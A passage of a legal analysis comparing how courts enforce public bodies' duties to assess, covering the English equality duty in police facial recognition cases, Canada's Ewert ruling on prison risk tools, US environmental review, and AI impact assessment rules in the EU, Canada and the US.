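A civil servant finished the missing assessment four days before the appeal hearing, a year after the minister laid the rules, and concluded that staff were not using restraint in a discriminatory way. Lord Justice Buxton accepted that the author had acted in good faith. But he observed that the assessment could save the rules only if it reached a particular conclusion, and that accepting it would send "quite the wrong message to public bodies". The court quashed the rules.

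The same worry applies to a police force that tests its software only after someone has sued, because the people commissioning the test know which answer they need. An independent laboratory that publishes its method and all its results reduces the danger, but the force still chooses which threshold to ask about and how to describe the findings to a judge.

Later judges were less willing to quash decisions. In the 2016 *West Berkshire* case on national planning guidance, the Court of Appeal had strong reservations about setting a decision aside as a "disciplinary measure". It focused on whether the late assessment was adequate and honest, and left the guidance in place.

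### When the outcome would have been the same

Section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, which applies to claims filed since 13 April 2015, requires the High Court to refuse relief if it appears "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant "would not have been substantially different" without the unlawful conduct. Previously, judges could choose to refuse relief on this ground if the outcome would "inevitably" have been the same. A court may disregard the requirement only for reasons of "exceptional public interest", which it must certify. A similar test applies when a judge decides whether to let a claim proceed.

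Section 31(2A) fits awkwardly with the equality duty. Under section 149, a court reviews how an authority reached its decision, not the merits of the decision. Section 31(2A) requires the court to predict what the authority would have decided if it had complied with the duty. Because the duty to have due regard never requires a particular result, an authority can nearly always say that it would have made the same decision.

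The argument succeeded in *Coulthard*. In late 2023 the government banned XL Bully dogs unless their owners obtained an exemption. Its first equality assessments were a few lines long. Officials wrote that they knew of no evidence that people with protected characteristics were more likely to own these dogs, and concluded that the ban would not affect those people unfairly.

A fuller assessment followed in May 2024, months after the ban took effect. In it, the government recognised that some groups would find it harder to meet one condition for an exemption, which required the dog to live at the owner's address for all but 30 days a year. This could be a problem for someone who needed long treatment away from home, or for a woman fleeing domestic abuse. The government considered these effects proportionate to protecting the public and left the challenged orders unchanged.

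Mrs Justice Lang held that the government had breached section 149 when it made the orders. She also held that the May 2024 assessment was lawful and showed that an earlier one would have led to the same orders, so she had to refuse relief. The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2025. Lord Justice Singh rejected the argument that there is always an exceptional public interest in granting relief where rules create criminal offences or affect protected groups. He said setting the ban aside would "over-remedy" a relatively limited breach.

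The campaigners had asked the court to set aside the whole ban, and suggested a limited declaration only at the end of the appeal, which Singh thought far too late. He noted that courts have sometimes granted a declaration to mark a breach, but his example, the university fees case, predates section 31(2A). He did not say whether that section would have allowed a declaration here.

### Whether an authority can say that testing would have changed nothing

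A police force that never tested its software could make the government's argument that a test would have found no bias, or that it would have used the cameras whatever the result. The Court of Appeal did not have to consider this argument in *Bridges* because the force agreed to a declaration.

The cases suggest that much depends on what the authority has done by the time of the hearing. The government had a complete assessment in *Coulthard*, but in *C (A Minor)* there was still no adequate one when the lower court heard the case. Singh called this the most significant difference between the two cases.

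In a 2026 case, Mr Justice Cavanagh refused to withhold a declaration merely because the Home Office's equality assessment was still in progress. Border Force officers had held Rosina Davis, a Ghanaian woman with permission to live in Britain, for half an hour at Heathrow because of a marker that staff should have deleted from the department's system. According to Solicitors Journal's *Rosina Davis v SSHD* (2026), the Home Office conceded that it had no completed equality assessment for the powers its officers had used. Another judge had found the same failing more than three years earlier, and Cavanagh remarked on the lack of urgency.

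A police force with no test results by the hearing is therefore badly placed, because it has to persuade a judge that a particular result is highly likely without having tested for it. The manufacturer's assurances did not help South Wales Police show that it had complied, and they would be a poor basis for predicting the result of an independent test.

A force that tests late is better placed to resist a remedy, and the effect can be perverse. If it commissions a test a month before trial and the software treats all groups alike, the judge will probably accept that an earlier test would have changed nothing. If the test finds that innocent Black people set off three times as many alerts as innocent white people, and the force raises its threshold, then an earlier test would probably have changed something, so section 31(2A) is no obstacle to a remedy. But if the force reads the same result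 and changes nothing, it can argue that it would have ignored an earlier test too, which gives it a stronger defence than a force that acted on the result.

A claimant can answer with Buxton's point that people defending a decision in court are not in the same position as people who have yet to take it. A chief constable who had known about the gap before signing the contract might have bought a different product. The claimant can also use the new figures in a claim for indirect discrimination, where the force has to justify the gap itself.

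Section 31(2A) also allows a narrower defence because it refers to the outcome "for the applicant". A passer-by like Bridges, whom the software never flagged, would have had his face scanned however well the force had tested the software. The campaigners in *Coulthard* said this wording made the section unsuitable for public interest cases. Singh replied that Lang's reasoning covered everyone affected by the ban. If courts follow Singh, a force would have to show that its use of the software as a whole, and not only the outcome for the applicant, would have been much the same.

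### Suspended quashing orders

The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 allowed judges who quash a decision to delay the quashing until a set date and to limit the quashing's retrospective effect. They can also attach conditions. Before using either power, a judge has to consider, among other things, who would benefit from an immediate order, who has relied on the decision, and what the authority proposes to do.

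A delayed quashing order could suit cases about untested software. A judge might quash a police force's decision to use facial recognition with effect in six months, on condition that the force commissions an independent test within two months. That would supply the deadline missing from *Bridges* and *DXK*, and the force would lose its authority to continue if it did nothing. However, the law would treat the decision as valid until the order took effect, so the force could keep scanning people with untested software. No court seems to have made such an order in an equality duty case about software.

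The second power would not have helped the campaigners in *Coulthard*. Their complaint concerned the months before the May 2024 assessment, so they would have needed an order that quashed the ban for the past and left it in place for the future. The 2022 Act instead lets a court quash a decision for the future and leave its past effects in place. Section 31(2A) also has to be considered first, because if a judge must refuse relief, there is no quashing order to suspend.

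### What the ruling probably changed in policing

The *Bridges* order did not prevent South Wales Police from using its cameras. In the summer of 2022, two years after the judgment, they were running in Queen Street again during the National Physical Laboratory's tests. Those tests are the best candidate for a change caused by the equality ruling. They examined whether the software was biased, a question the judges said the force had never asked, and South Wales Police was one of the two forces that took part. But the link is an inference from timing and subject matter, and campaigners and journalists were also pressing the police about bias.

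The ruling's effect on policy documents is easier to trace, though it comes mainly from the Article 8 part, which concerned watchlists and locations. In March 2022 the College of Policing published national guidance on both.

Some measures that look like responses to the judgment predate it. The College's suggested ceiling of one false alert per 1,000 people scanned was already in South Wales Police's operating procedures of November 2018, which the Court of Appeal summarised in an annex. Under the same procedures, officers would not normally put children on a watchlist, because of "the reduced accuracy of the system when considering immature faces". So the force knew in 2018 that its software worked less well for one age group and had adjusted its practice, but it had evidently not asked whether accuracy also varied by race or sex.

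Other police forces now ask for evidence about bias before they buy software, as Essex Police did, probably partly because of *Bridges*. Essex paused its use of the software in 2025 more immediately because of a critical study and a run of false alerts. The ruling may still have contributed indirectly, since a force that had never measured its software would have had no such study to react to.

### The spread of live facial recognition

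Police use of live facial recognition has grown greatly since the judgment. The Metropolitan Police began using it operationally in 2020, according to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), a critical account by a Green Party member of the London Assembly. The force later tried remotely monitored cameras on lampposts and similar structures in Croydon. *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (SC Media, 2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed these cameras in six months and that police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. The force planned to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

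Nottinghamshire Police was among the forces planning to start using facial recognition. In August 2026 eight organisations, including Liberty, which had supported Bridges, asked it to stop (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt*). They objected to its description of the technology as "just another tool to fight crime".

Police use of facial recognition expanded partly because software improved, ministers were supportive, and forces short of money saw a way to find wanted people. The judgment may also have made expansion a little easier, because it set no limit on how many people the police may scan, and a force could fix the defects it identified with a clearer policy and a proper test. A force with both faces less legal risk than South Wales Police did in 2017. Parliament may yet change the law, since the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police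 using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in November.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published its views on police use of facial recognition in October 2019, before the appeal, and took part in *Bridges*. It did not formally audit a force's use of the technology until 2025, starting with South Wales and Gwent. Biometric Update's *ICO ‘encouraged’ by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* quotes the ICO's finding of "a high level of assurance" about the forces' processes and procedures.

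That is a marked improvement for a force whose data protection impact assessment the Court of Appeal had declared inadequate five years earlier, and the declaration very likely contributed. However, Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* notes that the ICO agreed the scope of the audit with the two forces. The audit tested compliance with data protection law, so it could not establish that either force was meeting the equality duty.

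The ICO went on to audit other forces. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes these audits as part of the ICO's strategy on AI and biometrics, not as a response to *Bridges*. At Leicestershire Police, the ICO examined only retrospective searches because the force was not using live cameras. Essex Police had already paused its deployments when the auditors arrived.

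Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reports that the ICO made 107 recommendations across five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. In August 2026 Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner, urged every force in England and Wales to use the findings. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition* (Muncaster, 2026) reports her saying that compliance was inconsistent, that "significant improvements are still needed", and that a growing number of forces were introducing live facial recognition with no experience of using it in public. She also listed checking that systems are accurate and reducing the risk of bias as an area for improvement. Six years earlier, the Court of Appeal had said it hoped all forces would do this.

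Compliance was weaker still for retrospective searches. In December 2025, the Home Office published the test showing racial bias in the algorithm police used to search their national database. Keaney complained in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that her office had learned of the problem only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. *Bridges* had concerned only live cameras, but it was clear without a second judgment that the equality duty also applied to the database searches.

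## Similar duties that courts have enforced in data protection, prisons and environmental law

Data protection law requires police forces to write an assessment before they start, and the Information Commissioner audits them under that law. The equality duty in England has no such requirement. Canadian prison law and US environmental law also require public bodies to check something before relying on it or approving it, and judges in both countries have had to decide what happens when they don't.

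### The data protection ground in *Bridges*

Section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires a police force to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The DPIA must include measures to deal with those risks. Because the Act requires this assessment, a claimant doesn't have to argue about whether the force needed to produce a document.

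The High Court had to decide how closely to examine the data protection impact assessment that South Wales Police had written. It said a force would breach section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 if it had approached the assessment on a footing that was "demonstrably false" or in a manner that was "clearly lacking". This test leaves ordinary judgments about risk to the force, and the court found no breach.

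On appeal, Bridges's lawyers criticised the DPIA for not recognising that the cameras processed the data of people who were not on a watchlist, and for treating those people's privacy rights as unaffected. The Court of Appeal thought some of the criticism unfair, because the force had written that it intended to process as many people as possible at each deployment. The force had also discussed Article 8, the right to private life, and concluded that it would comply if it used the system as described.

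That conclusion was wrong because the judges had already upheld Bridges's first ground, about officers' discretion over watchlists and locations. A DPIA that assumed no infringement could not properly assess the risks to people's rights or set out measures to address them. The judges called this the "inevitable consequence" of their earlier finding. They did not say whether they were applying the High Court's test, though a mistaken assumption about the law fits the words "demonstrably false" fairly well.

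The ruling was harsh on the force in one respect, because two High Court judges had made the same mistake about Article 8. It gives little guidance on how thorough a DPIA must be when its author gets the law right.

The judgment also leaves open what the law requires a DPIA to say about bias. The Information Commissioner's barrister, Gerry Facenna, complained that the force had not addressed the potential for racial and gender bias. He added that a false alert could expose an innocent person to police intervention and lead the force to keep their data for longer. The judges did not rule on either point because the ground of appeal specified two other errors.

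A future claimant could reasonably argue that a DPIA which ignores a well-known weakness of the technology is "clearly lacking", since a wrongful stop is a risk to someone's rights. The argument would have added little in *Bridges*, where the same omission breached the equality duty. It would matter more against a shop that scans its customers' faces, because the UK's general data protection rules require DPIAs from private companies too, and the equality duty does not normally apply to them.

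### The risk scores in *Ewert*

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, used five psychological and statistical tools to assess him. One scores people for psychopathy, and the others estimate the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. The service considered the results when it set his security level, refused him escorted trips outside prison and decided whether to recommend parole.

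In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), an Indigenous prisoner challenged the Correctional Service of Canada's use of psychological and risk assessment tools that researchers had developed and tested mostly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert argued that nobody had shown that the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. He relied on section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act, which requires the service to "take all reasonable steps to ensure that any information about an offender that ...". Seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges held that the service had breached this section.

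Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, gave evidence similar to Anil Jain's in *Bridges*. He thought the tools were more likely than not to work differently for Indigenous people to some degree, but he could not say whether the bias was small enough to tolerate or profound.

The Federal Court of Appeal had rejected the claim because Ewert had not shown that the tools produced false results for Indigenous prisoners, or were likely to. The Supreme Court disagreed. Mr Justice Wagner, for the majority, said the question was whether the service had taken all reasonable steps to avoid relying on inaccurate information, not whether it had relied on any. A claimant may in practice have to show some reason to doubt the information, and Ewert had done that. Two years later, in *Bridges*, the English Court of Appeal corrected much the same mistake by the High Court.

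The government made two arguments about the wording of section 24(1). One was that the section concerned record-keeping and only required the service to write the scores down correctly. Wagner replied that Parliament could easily have said so, and that a duty merely to keep accurate records would hardly need qualifying with "all reasonable steps". The two dissenting judges accepted the government's reading. They pointed out that the next subsection lets prisoners ask for corrections to their files, which makes sense for a wrong date of birth but not for a badly validated test. The dissenters have a point about the section's context, but the words "any information" are hard to read that narrowly.

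The government also argued that a statistical score cannot be "accurate" or "inaccurate", only better or worse at prediction. Wagner answered that in this context the service had to take steps to rely on scores that predicted risk strongly. He thought the government's defence of the tools as objective and scientifically validated was all the more reason to check them.

### What the prison service should have done

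Wagner stressed that "all reasonable steps", which sounds like the stricter reading of *Bridges*, did not mean all possible steps, and that what it required would vary with the context. He did not need to define it precisely, because the service had done nothing to validate the five tools, although it had known of the concerns since 2000. It had studied other tools for this kind of bias and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners, and the trial judge had found that research on these five would be challenging but feasible.

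Wagner also relied on a principle in the same Act that prison policies must respect ethnic and cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. He read it as a direction to pursue fairer results, not just identical treatment. If the tools overestimated the risk that Indigenous prisoners posed, those prisoners could spend longer in harsher conditions and lose access to programmes that might have helped them towards release. Underestimating the risk would endanger the public.

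If the service wanted to keep using the tools, Wagner required it, at a minimum, to research whether, and how far, they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to stop using them on those prisoners or change how it used them. The Court of Appeal, by contrast, did not tell South Wales Police what to do with a test result. In its *Case in Brief*, a plain-language summary, the Supreme Court of Canada stated the rule a little more strongly than Wagner had, writing that prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous inmates.

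### Why the constitutional claims failed

All nine judges also rejected Ewert's claims under the *Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms*. He argued that using untested tools was arbitrary and so breached section 7, which protects liberty and security of the person. To succeed, he had to show that using them on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection with the aim of predicting reoffending. Hart's evidence did not show this, because a tool can work less well for one group and still have some predictive value. Ewert also asked the court to recognise a new constitutional principle that the state must obey the law, but his lawyers presented no detailed argument for it.

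His claim under section 15, the equality guarantee, failed because of a different gap in the evidence. He had shown a risk that the tools were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but not that they overestimated the danger these prisoners posed or that anyone had been treated more harshly as a result.

So the same expert evidence was enough for the statutory duty to check and too weak for the constitutional claims.

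### A declaration and little else

The trial judge's order was much stronger than the one Ewert ended up with. In 2015 he temporarily banned the service from using the scores on Ewert. He also said he intended to ban it from using the tools on any Indigenous prisoner until, at a minimum, a study had confirmed that the tools were reliable for that group.

The Supreme Court did not restore the ban. The trial judge had based it partly on the Charter claim, which had now failed, and the Supreme Court had heard no argument about whether section 24(1) alone could support it. The Court declared that the service had breached section 24(1), but made clear that this did not invalidate any decision the service had based on the scores. Wagner said Ewert could start new proceedings if he wanted a further remedy.

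Even the declaration was exceptional, because a Canadian court normally declines to grant one if the claimant has another adequate way to resolve the dispute, and prisoners have a statutory grievance procedure. Ewert had filed his first grievance about the tools in April 2000. The service admitted that it knew of no research validating them for Indigenous prisoners, and promised an independent opinion that it never obtained. In 2005 it told him that a review was under way. Courts rejected his first challenge in 2007 and 2008, partly because it was premature while the review continued, but at the trial in 2015 there was no evidence that the service had finished the research. Wagner thought Ewert should not have to start the grievance procedure again.

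The two dissenters would have refused the declaration as well, because they thought a prisoner should use judicial review to challenge a public body's breach of statute. But they shared the majority's concern about the service's inaction.

### What changed in Canadian prisons

The Office of the Correctional Investigator's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) reviews the six years after the ruling. As the ombudsman for federal prisoners, the office is expected to be critical, but the record it describes is poor. The service had published no response to the judgment. It was still using the tools and insisted that they were valid enough for Indigenous prisoners. Nobody had developed a new tool, and there was no timetable for doing so.

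The service had commissioned outside experts, under an agreement with the University of Regina, to review 91 studies of 22 risk assessment tools. They found that most tools met at least the minimum statistical standard for Indigenous people, but most also predicted less well for them than for others. Two tools that the service had developed were among the worst. Indigenous-led researchers at the university also gave the service a proposal for developing a new tool, but the ombudsman found no concrete plans to act on it.

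The ombudsman thinks part of the problem is that many of the service's tools rely on facts about a prisoner's past that cannot change, such as the number of previous convictions or age on first entering prison. Prisoners can't improve scores based on these facts by making progress. Historical injustice towards Indigenous people also affects these facts, so a tool can treat the effects of that injustice as signs of danger.

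The government's own research includes Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, which summarises a study of 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white men with convictions for sexual crimes. The study tested Static-99R, a revised version of one of Ewert's five tools. If one man who committed another sexual crime within ten years and one who did not were picked at random, the chance that the first had the higher score was 66% among Indigenous men and 72% among white men, where 50% would be no better than chance. The tool's predicted reoffending rates for Indigenous men also matched the actual rates well.

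The researchers found "no evidence of cultural bias" in Static-99R and supported its continued use. That is a generous description of a tool that ranked Indigenous men somewhat less accurately, although the match between predicted and actual rates counts in its favour. One of the three researchers had also helped to create the original Static-99. They were more critical of a related tool, Static-2002R, which overestimated reoffending among Indigenous men and ranked them poorly, though this result rested on only 101 Indigenous men. Overestimation was the danger Wagner had described, and nobody could have known which tool had the problem without testing both.

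The service's own account is more favourable. In its reply to the ombudsman, it promised annual public updates. The Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) describes studies of the Custody Rating Scale, which helps set a prisoner's first security level. The service's researchers, advised by an outside expert panel, found that the scale made valid predictions for every group they examined, including Indigenous men and women. The service is also developing guidance to help staff consider a prisoner's Indigenous social history. But the Custody Rating Scale was not one of the five tools in *Ewert*, and the ombudsman had wanted independent experts to do the research themselves.

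This research as a whole may come close to the minimum that Wagner set, which was to investigate. The service's response to the results is more doubtful. Wagner said that the service might have to stop using a tool or modify its use, but it has apparently treated a finding of "valid but less accurate" as permission to carry on.

Indigenous women have since gone to court over the Custody Rating Scale. *Federal Court of Appeal decision keeps class action alive* (Schofield, 2025) reports that the government did not dispute that the service classifies them collectively as higher security risks than other women. The Federal Court refused to let about 1,000 women sue as a group. In March 2025, the Federal Court of Appeal upheld that refusal but let them rewrite their equality claim and try again, which left the case at a preliminary stage seven years after *Ewert*.

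### The "hard look" in American environmental law

American courts have had much longer to work out how to enforce a duty to assess. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, federal agencies must prepare a detailed statement before taking "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The Act also covers private projects that need a federal permit, such as a pipeline or a railway. It does not itself create a right to sue, so challengers rely on a general statute that lets courts set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" agency decisions.

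Judges developed the "hard look" test in the 1970s to apply that standard. An agency must seriously examine the likely environmental effects, using adequate information, and explain its conclusions. The judge checks whether it did so but does not judge whether the project is a good idea.

*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) settled how far this goes. The US Forest Service had issued a permit for a ski resort in a Washington State mountain valley. Its impact statement discussed the threats to a mule deer herd and to air quality, and outlined ways to limit the damage. The federal appeals court held that the agency also needed a fully developed plan for limiting the damage, and a worst-case analysis if it lacked information about the deer.

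The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. An agency must discuss ways of reducing the harm in enough detail to show that it has considered them fairly, but the Act does not require it to adopt any. Justice Stevens wrote that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the whole herd, as long as it had first followed the procedure. He said the Act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. English judges describe section 149 in similar terms.

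### Why the Supreme Court told judges to defer

Over the following decades some lower courts read impact statements closely, and agencies wrote longer ones to protect themselves. The Surface Transportation Board's statement for an 88-mile railway connecting the oilfields of Utah's Uinta Basin to the national network ran to more than 3,600 pages. The appeals court in Washington, DC, set aside the railway's approval in 2023 because the Board had not properly considered the effects of more drilling in the basin and more refining elsewhere.

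In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Court held that courts owe agencies substantial deference under the Act, and that the Board did not have to consider projects separate in time and place from the railway. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, a law firm's note, quotes Justice Kavanaugh describing the Act as a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". He also remarked that Congress might not have meant courts to review impact statements at all.

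He also wrote that a gap in an impact statement does not necessarily require a court to set the approval aside, unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project if it had filled the gap. In England, section 31(2A) similarly denies a remedy when the outcome would very probably have been the same.

Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. A Columbia Law School blog suggests that the court may have clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), an article for the Cato Institute, two lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against government regulation, welcome the decision. They point out that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a challenger under the Act, but they consider its rejection of how lower courts had enforced the procedure new. They think that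 enforcement often ended projects.

South Wales Police would probably have lost even under the deferential approach. The Board could leave out oil wells because they were separate projects that it did not control. A facial recognition system's mistakes about passers-by, however, are an effect of the system itself, and the force had not studied them at all.

### Delay, and whether review changes projects

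The White House's Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that American impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and that a quarter took more than six. Some of that time has nothing to do with the Act, since a project may be waiting for money, a design or another permit.

Litigation adds more time. In 2024 the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permits, published a study of 387 appeal court cases from 2013 to 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between an agency publishing its assessment and the end of the appeal. Agencies won about 80% of the cases, so most of the challenges took time without overturning the decision. However, disputes that reach an appeal court are likely to be the most bitterly fought.

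It is harder to find out whether the assessments improve projects, because nobody can observe what an agency would have approved without one. Officials may drop a damaging route early because they would have to describe the damage in public, and that decision would not appear in any court record. Even when a project fails, the cause can be unclear. The Forest Service won the ski resort case in the Supreme Court and the developers could proceed, but the resort never opened. Opponents had kept fighting it on other grounds, including water rights, so time and money may have mattered more than anything in the impact statement.

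People may also sue to delay a project rather than to obtain information. Kavanaugh complained that opponents had come to use the Act to slow projects down, and he listed wind turbines among those affected. Congress had already responded in 2023 by setting page limits and deadlines for impact statements.

### The features that recur

The duties differ in subject and country, but claimants who enforced them needed similar things.

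| Duty | When it applies | What the body must write | What judges ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality duty (England) | Whenever a public authority exercises its functions | No set document | Did it take reasonable steps to find out? |
| DPIA | Before data processing likely to be high risk | A DPIA | Was the footing false, or the work clearly lacking? |
| Prison information (Canada) | Whenever the service uses information about an offender | No set document | Did it take all reasonable steps to ensure accuracy? |
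| Environmental review (US) | Before a major federal action with significant effects | A detailed statement | Did it take a hard look and explain itself reasonably? |

A clear trigger for the duty keeps a claimant from losing before the court looks at the facts. Much of the argument in *Ewert* was about whether a risk score counted as "information", and two judges thought it did not in the sense Ewert needed. But a broader trigger requires an authority to do the work more often, and the American experience suggests that lawmakers and judges will lose patience if that work becomes expensive.

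Each claimant also needed a record. Where the law prescribes a document, a court can see at once that it is missing or rests on a mistake, as the court did with the DPIA. Ewert had no such document to challenge, but he had the service's replies to his grievances, in which it admitted it knew of no supporting research. He got those replies by complaining for years, which few people would do.

In all these cases the judges applied some version of a reasonableness test and left the final choice to the public body. This has let courts enforce the duties without deciding whether a particular tool is biased or a particular railway is worth building. It also lets an authority investigate, find a problem and continue, as the Canadian prison service has done.

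The cases differ most in the orders that courts made. Environmental challengers could often get an approval set aside, which gave agencies a strong reason to take the assessment seriously and opponents a strong reason to sue. Ewert got a declaration, and six years later the ombudsman found the tools still in use. The Canadian trial judge's planned order lay between these two. He would have barred the service from using the tools on Indigenous prisoners until a study showed that they worked. The service could have ended the ban by doing the research, and kept using the tools on other prisoners in the meantime.

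## Whether assessments required by AI rules could be enforced the same way

Several governments require public bodies to assess AI systems before using them. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the US memo M-25-21, which governs how federal agencies use AI, are all detailed enough to compare with the equality duty. They set out what an authority must do in advance more clearly than section 149 does, but they are much less clear about whether anyone can challenge a bad assessment in court.

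| | Equality duty (England) | Article 27 (EU) | Directive (Canada) | Memo M-25-21 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Public authorities and others exercising public functions | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Federal departments | Federal agencies |
| When | Whenever they exercise a function | Before first use of a high-risk system | Before launch, and after significant changes | Before using high-impact AI |
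| What they must investigate | Whatever is reasonable in the circumstances | Whom the system will affect and how it could harm them | A set list of questions, bias tests and, for riskier systems, peer review | Test results, data quality and likely effects |
| Equality | The whole subject | One fundamental right among several | Bias, and effects on different groups | "Unlawful discrimination" |
| Publication | Not normally required | A summary, except for police and migration systems | Yes, before launch | A list of uses and waivers, but not the assessment |
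| Who may challenge, and where | Anyone with a sufficient interest, in the High Court | Anyone, by complaint to a regulator; access to court depends on national law | A person affected by a decision, in the Federal Court, on general grounds | A person harmed by an agency's action, in a federal court, on general grounds |
| What follows a failure | A declaration, quashing order or mandatory order | Corrective measures, and any penalties in national law | Internal management measures | The agency must stop using the system or obtain a waiver |

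### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists by use. These include systems that help to decide who receives public benefits, mark exams, or assist police and immigration officials. Article 27 applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system, rather than its developers. According to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the article covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. It excludes systems that run critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply.

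Before first using the system, the deployer must record how and how often it will do so, which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific harm it could do them, how humans will supervise it, and what will happen if the harm occurs. The text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page requires the deployer to send the result, on a standard template, to a national regulator called the market surveillance authority, and to update the assessment when circumstances change. The regulator does not have to approve the assessment before the deployer starts.

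Article 27 comes closest to an equality duty in its question about harm to particular groups, which would cover a model that wrongly accuses disabled people more often than others. But the article does not mention error rates or testing, and a deployer could name the risk in one line without measuring it. Section 149 is even less specific, but judges have spent twenty years working out what it requires.

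Article 27 will have no case law for some time. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2024 text allowed until August 2030 for high-risk systems that public authorities already had.

### Who could enforce Article 27

Anyone who believes that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority without having to show that the system affected them. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. A person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system can also demand an explanation of the part the system played.

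National equality bodies have stronger powers. They can obtain the documents the Act requires, including the assessment, when they need them for their work. If the documents do not show whether the authority breached people's rights, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. An equality body with enough staff could therefore obtain measured error rates for each group, which Edward Bridges could not. Two EU directives, which member states had to implement by June 2026, also require these states to give equality bodies some role in court, such as supporting a victim's claim.

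The penalties are weaker. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for certain breaches. These include breaches of a deployer's ordinary duties under Article 26 but not of Article 27, so any fine for a missing assessment depends on national law. Each member state also decides how far to fine its own public authorities.

Nobody yet knows whether an individual could rely on Article 27 directly in a national court. EU law generally allows this when a provision is clear enough and protects the person relying on it. The most encouraging precedent is *Wells* (2004), in which a woman complained that the authorities had let work resume at a quarry near her home in Wales without the environmental assessment EU law required. The EU's Court of Justice held that she could rely on the requirement, and that the national authorities had to remedy the omission, for instance by suspending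 the permission. Failing to do any Article 27 assessment looks similar. A claimant would find it harder to challenge a superficial assessment, because the article sets no standard for how thorough it must be.

### Canada's published questionnaires

The Canadian directive has governed federal departments since 2019. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers systems that support administrative decisions as well as those that make them. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having an official take the final decision. If the department significantly modifies a system, it must complete a new assessment.

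The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers place a system on one of four impact levels, which determines what else the department must do. If a department earns at least 80% of the marks for mitigation, the tool takes 15% off its risk score. A system with 55% of the maximum risk score drops to just under 47%, which moves it from the third level to the second, where a human no longer has to make the final decision.

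The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires more work on equality than Article 27 does. A department must complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus while developing a system. This analysis covers age, disability, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation as well as gender, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* strengthened the rules on bias testing. They also require departments to publish the questionnaire results and at least a summary of any peer review before launching a system. Outsiders can read the assessment before the system makes its first decision, which the couples flagged by the Home Office's sham marriage tool could not do.

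The revised wording in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) excludes systems "operating in test environments". A trial on real applicants should not fall under this exclusion, because it affects their decisions. That reading would match the Court of Appeal's response when South Wales Police called its deployments a trial.

The directive is an instruction from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run, and a department that ignores it answers to the Board. A refused applicant can ask the Federal Court to review the decision and can cite a missing assessment as a sign of carelessness, but the court does not have to treat the directive as law. In *Haghshenas*, a 2023 visa case, the judge said the question was whether the refusal was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI. Jeffrey Ewert's case about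 prison risk scores was stronger because he could point to an Act of Parliament.

Benoit Deshaies, who works on the assessment process at the Treasury Board, told the World Privacy Forum that assessments had improved over the process's first five years. He is not a neutral judge, but his claim is plausible, because officials have a reason to write better answers when they know journalists will read them.

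### US rules that agencies enforce against themselves

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the President, issued M-25-21 in April 2025. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

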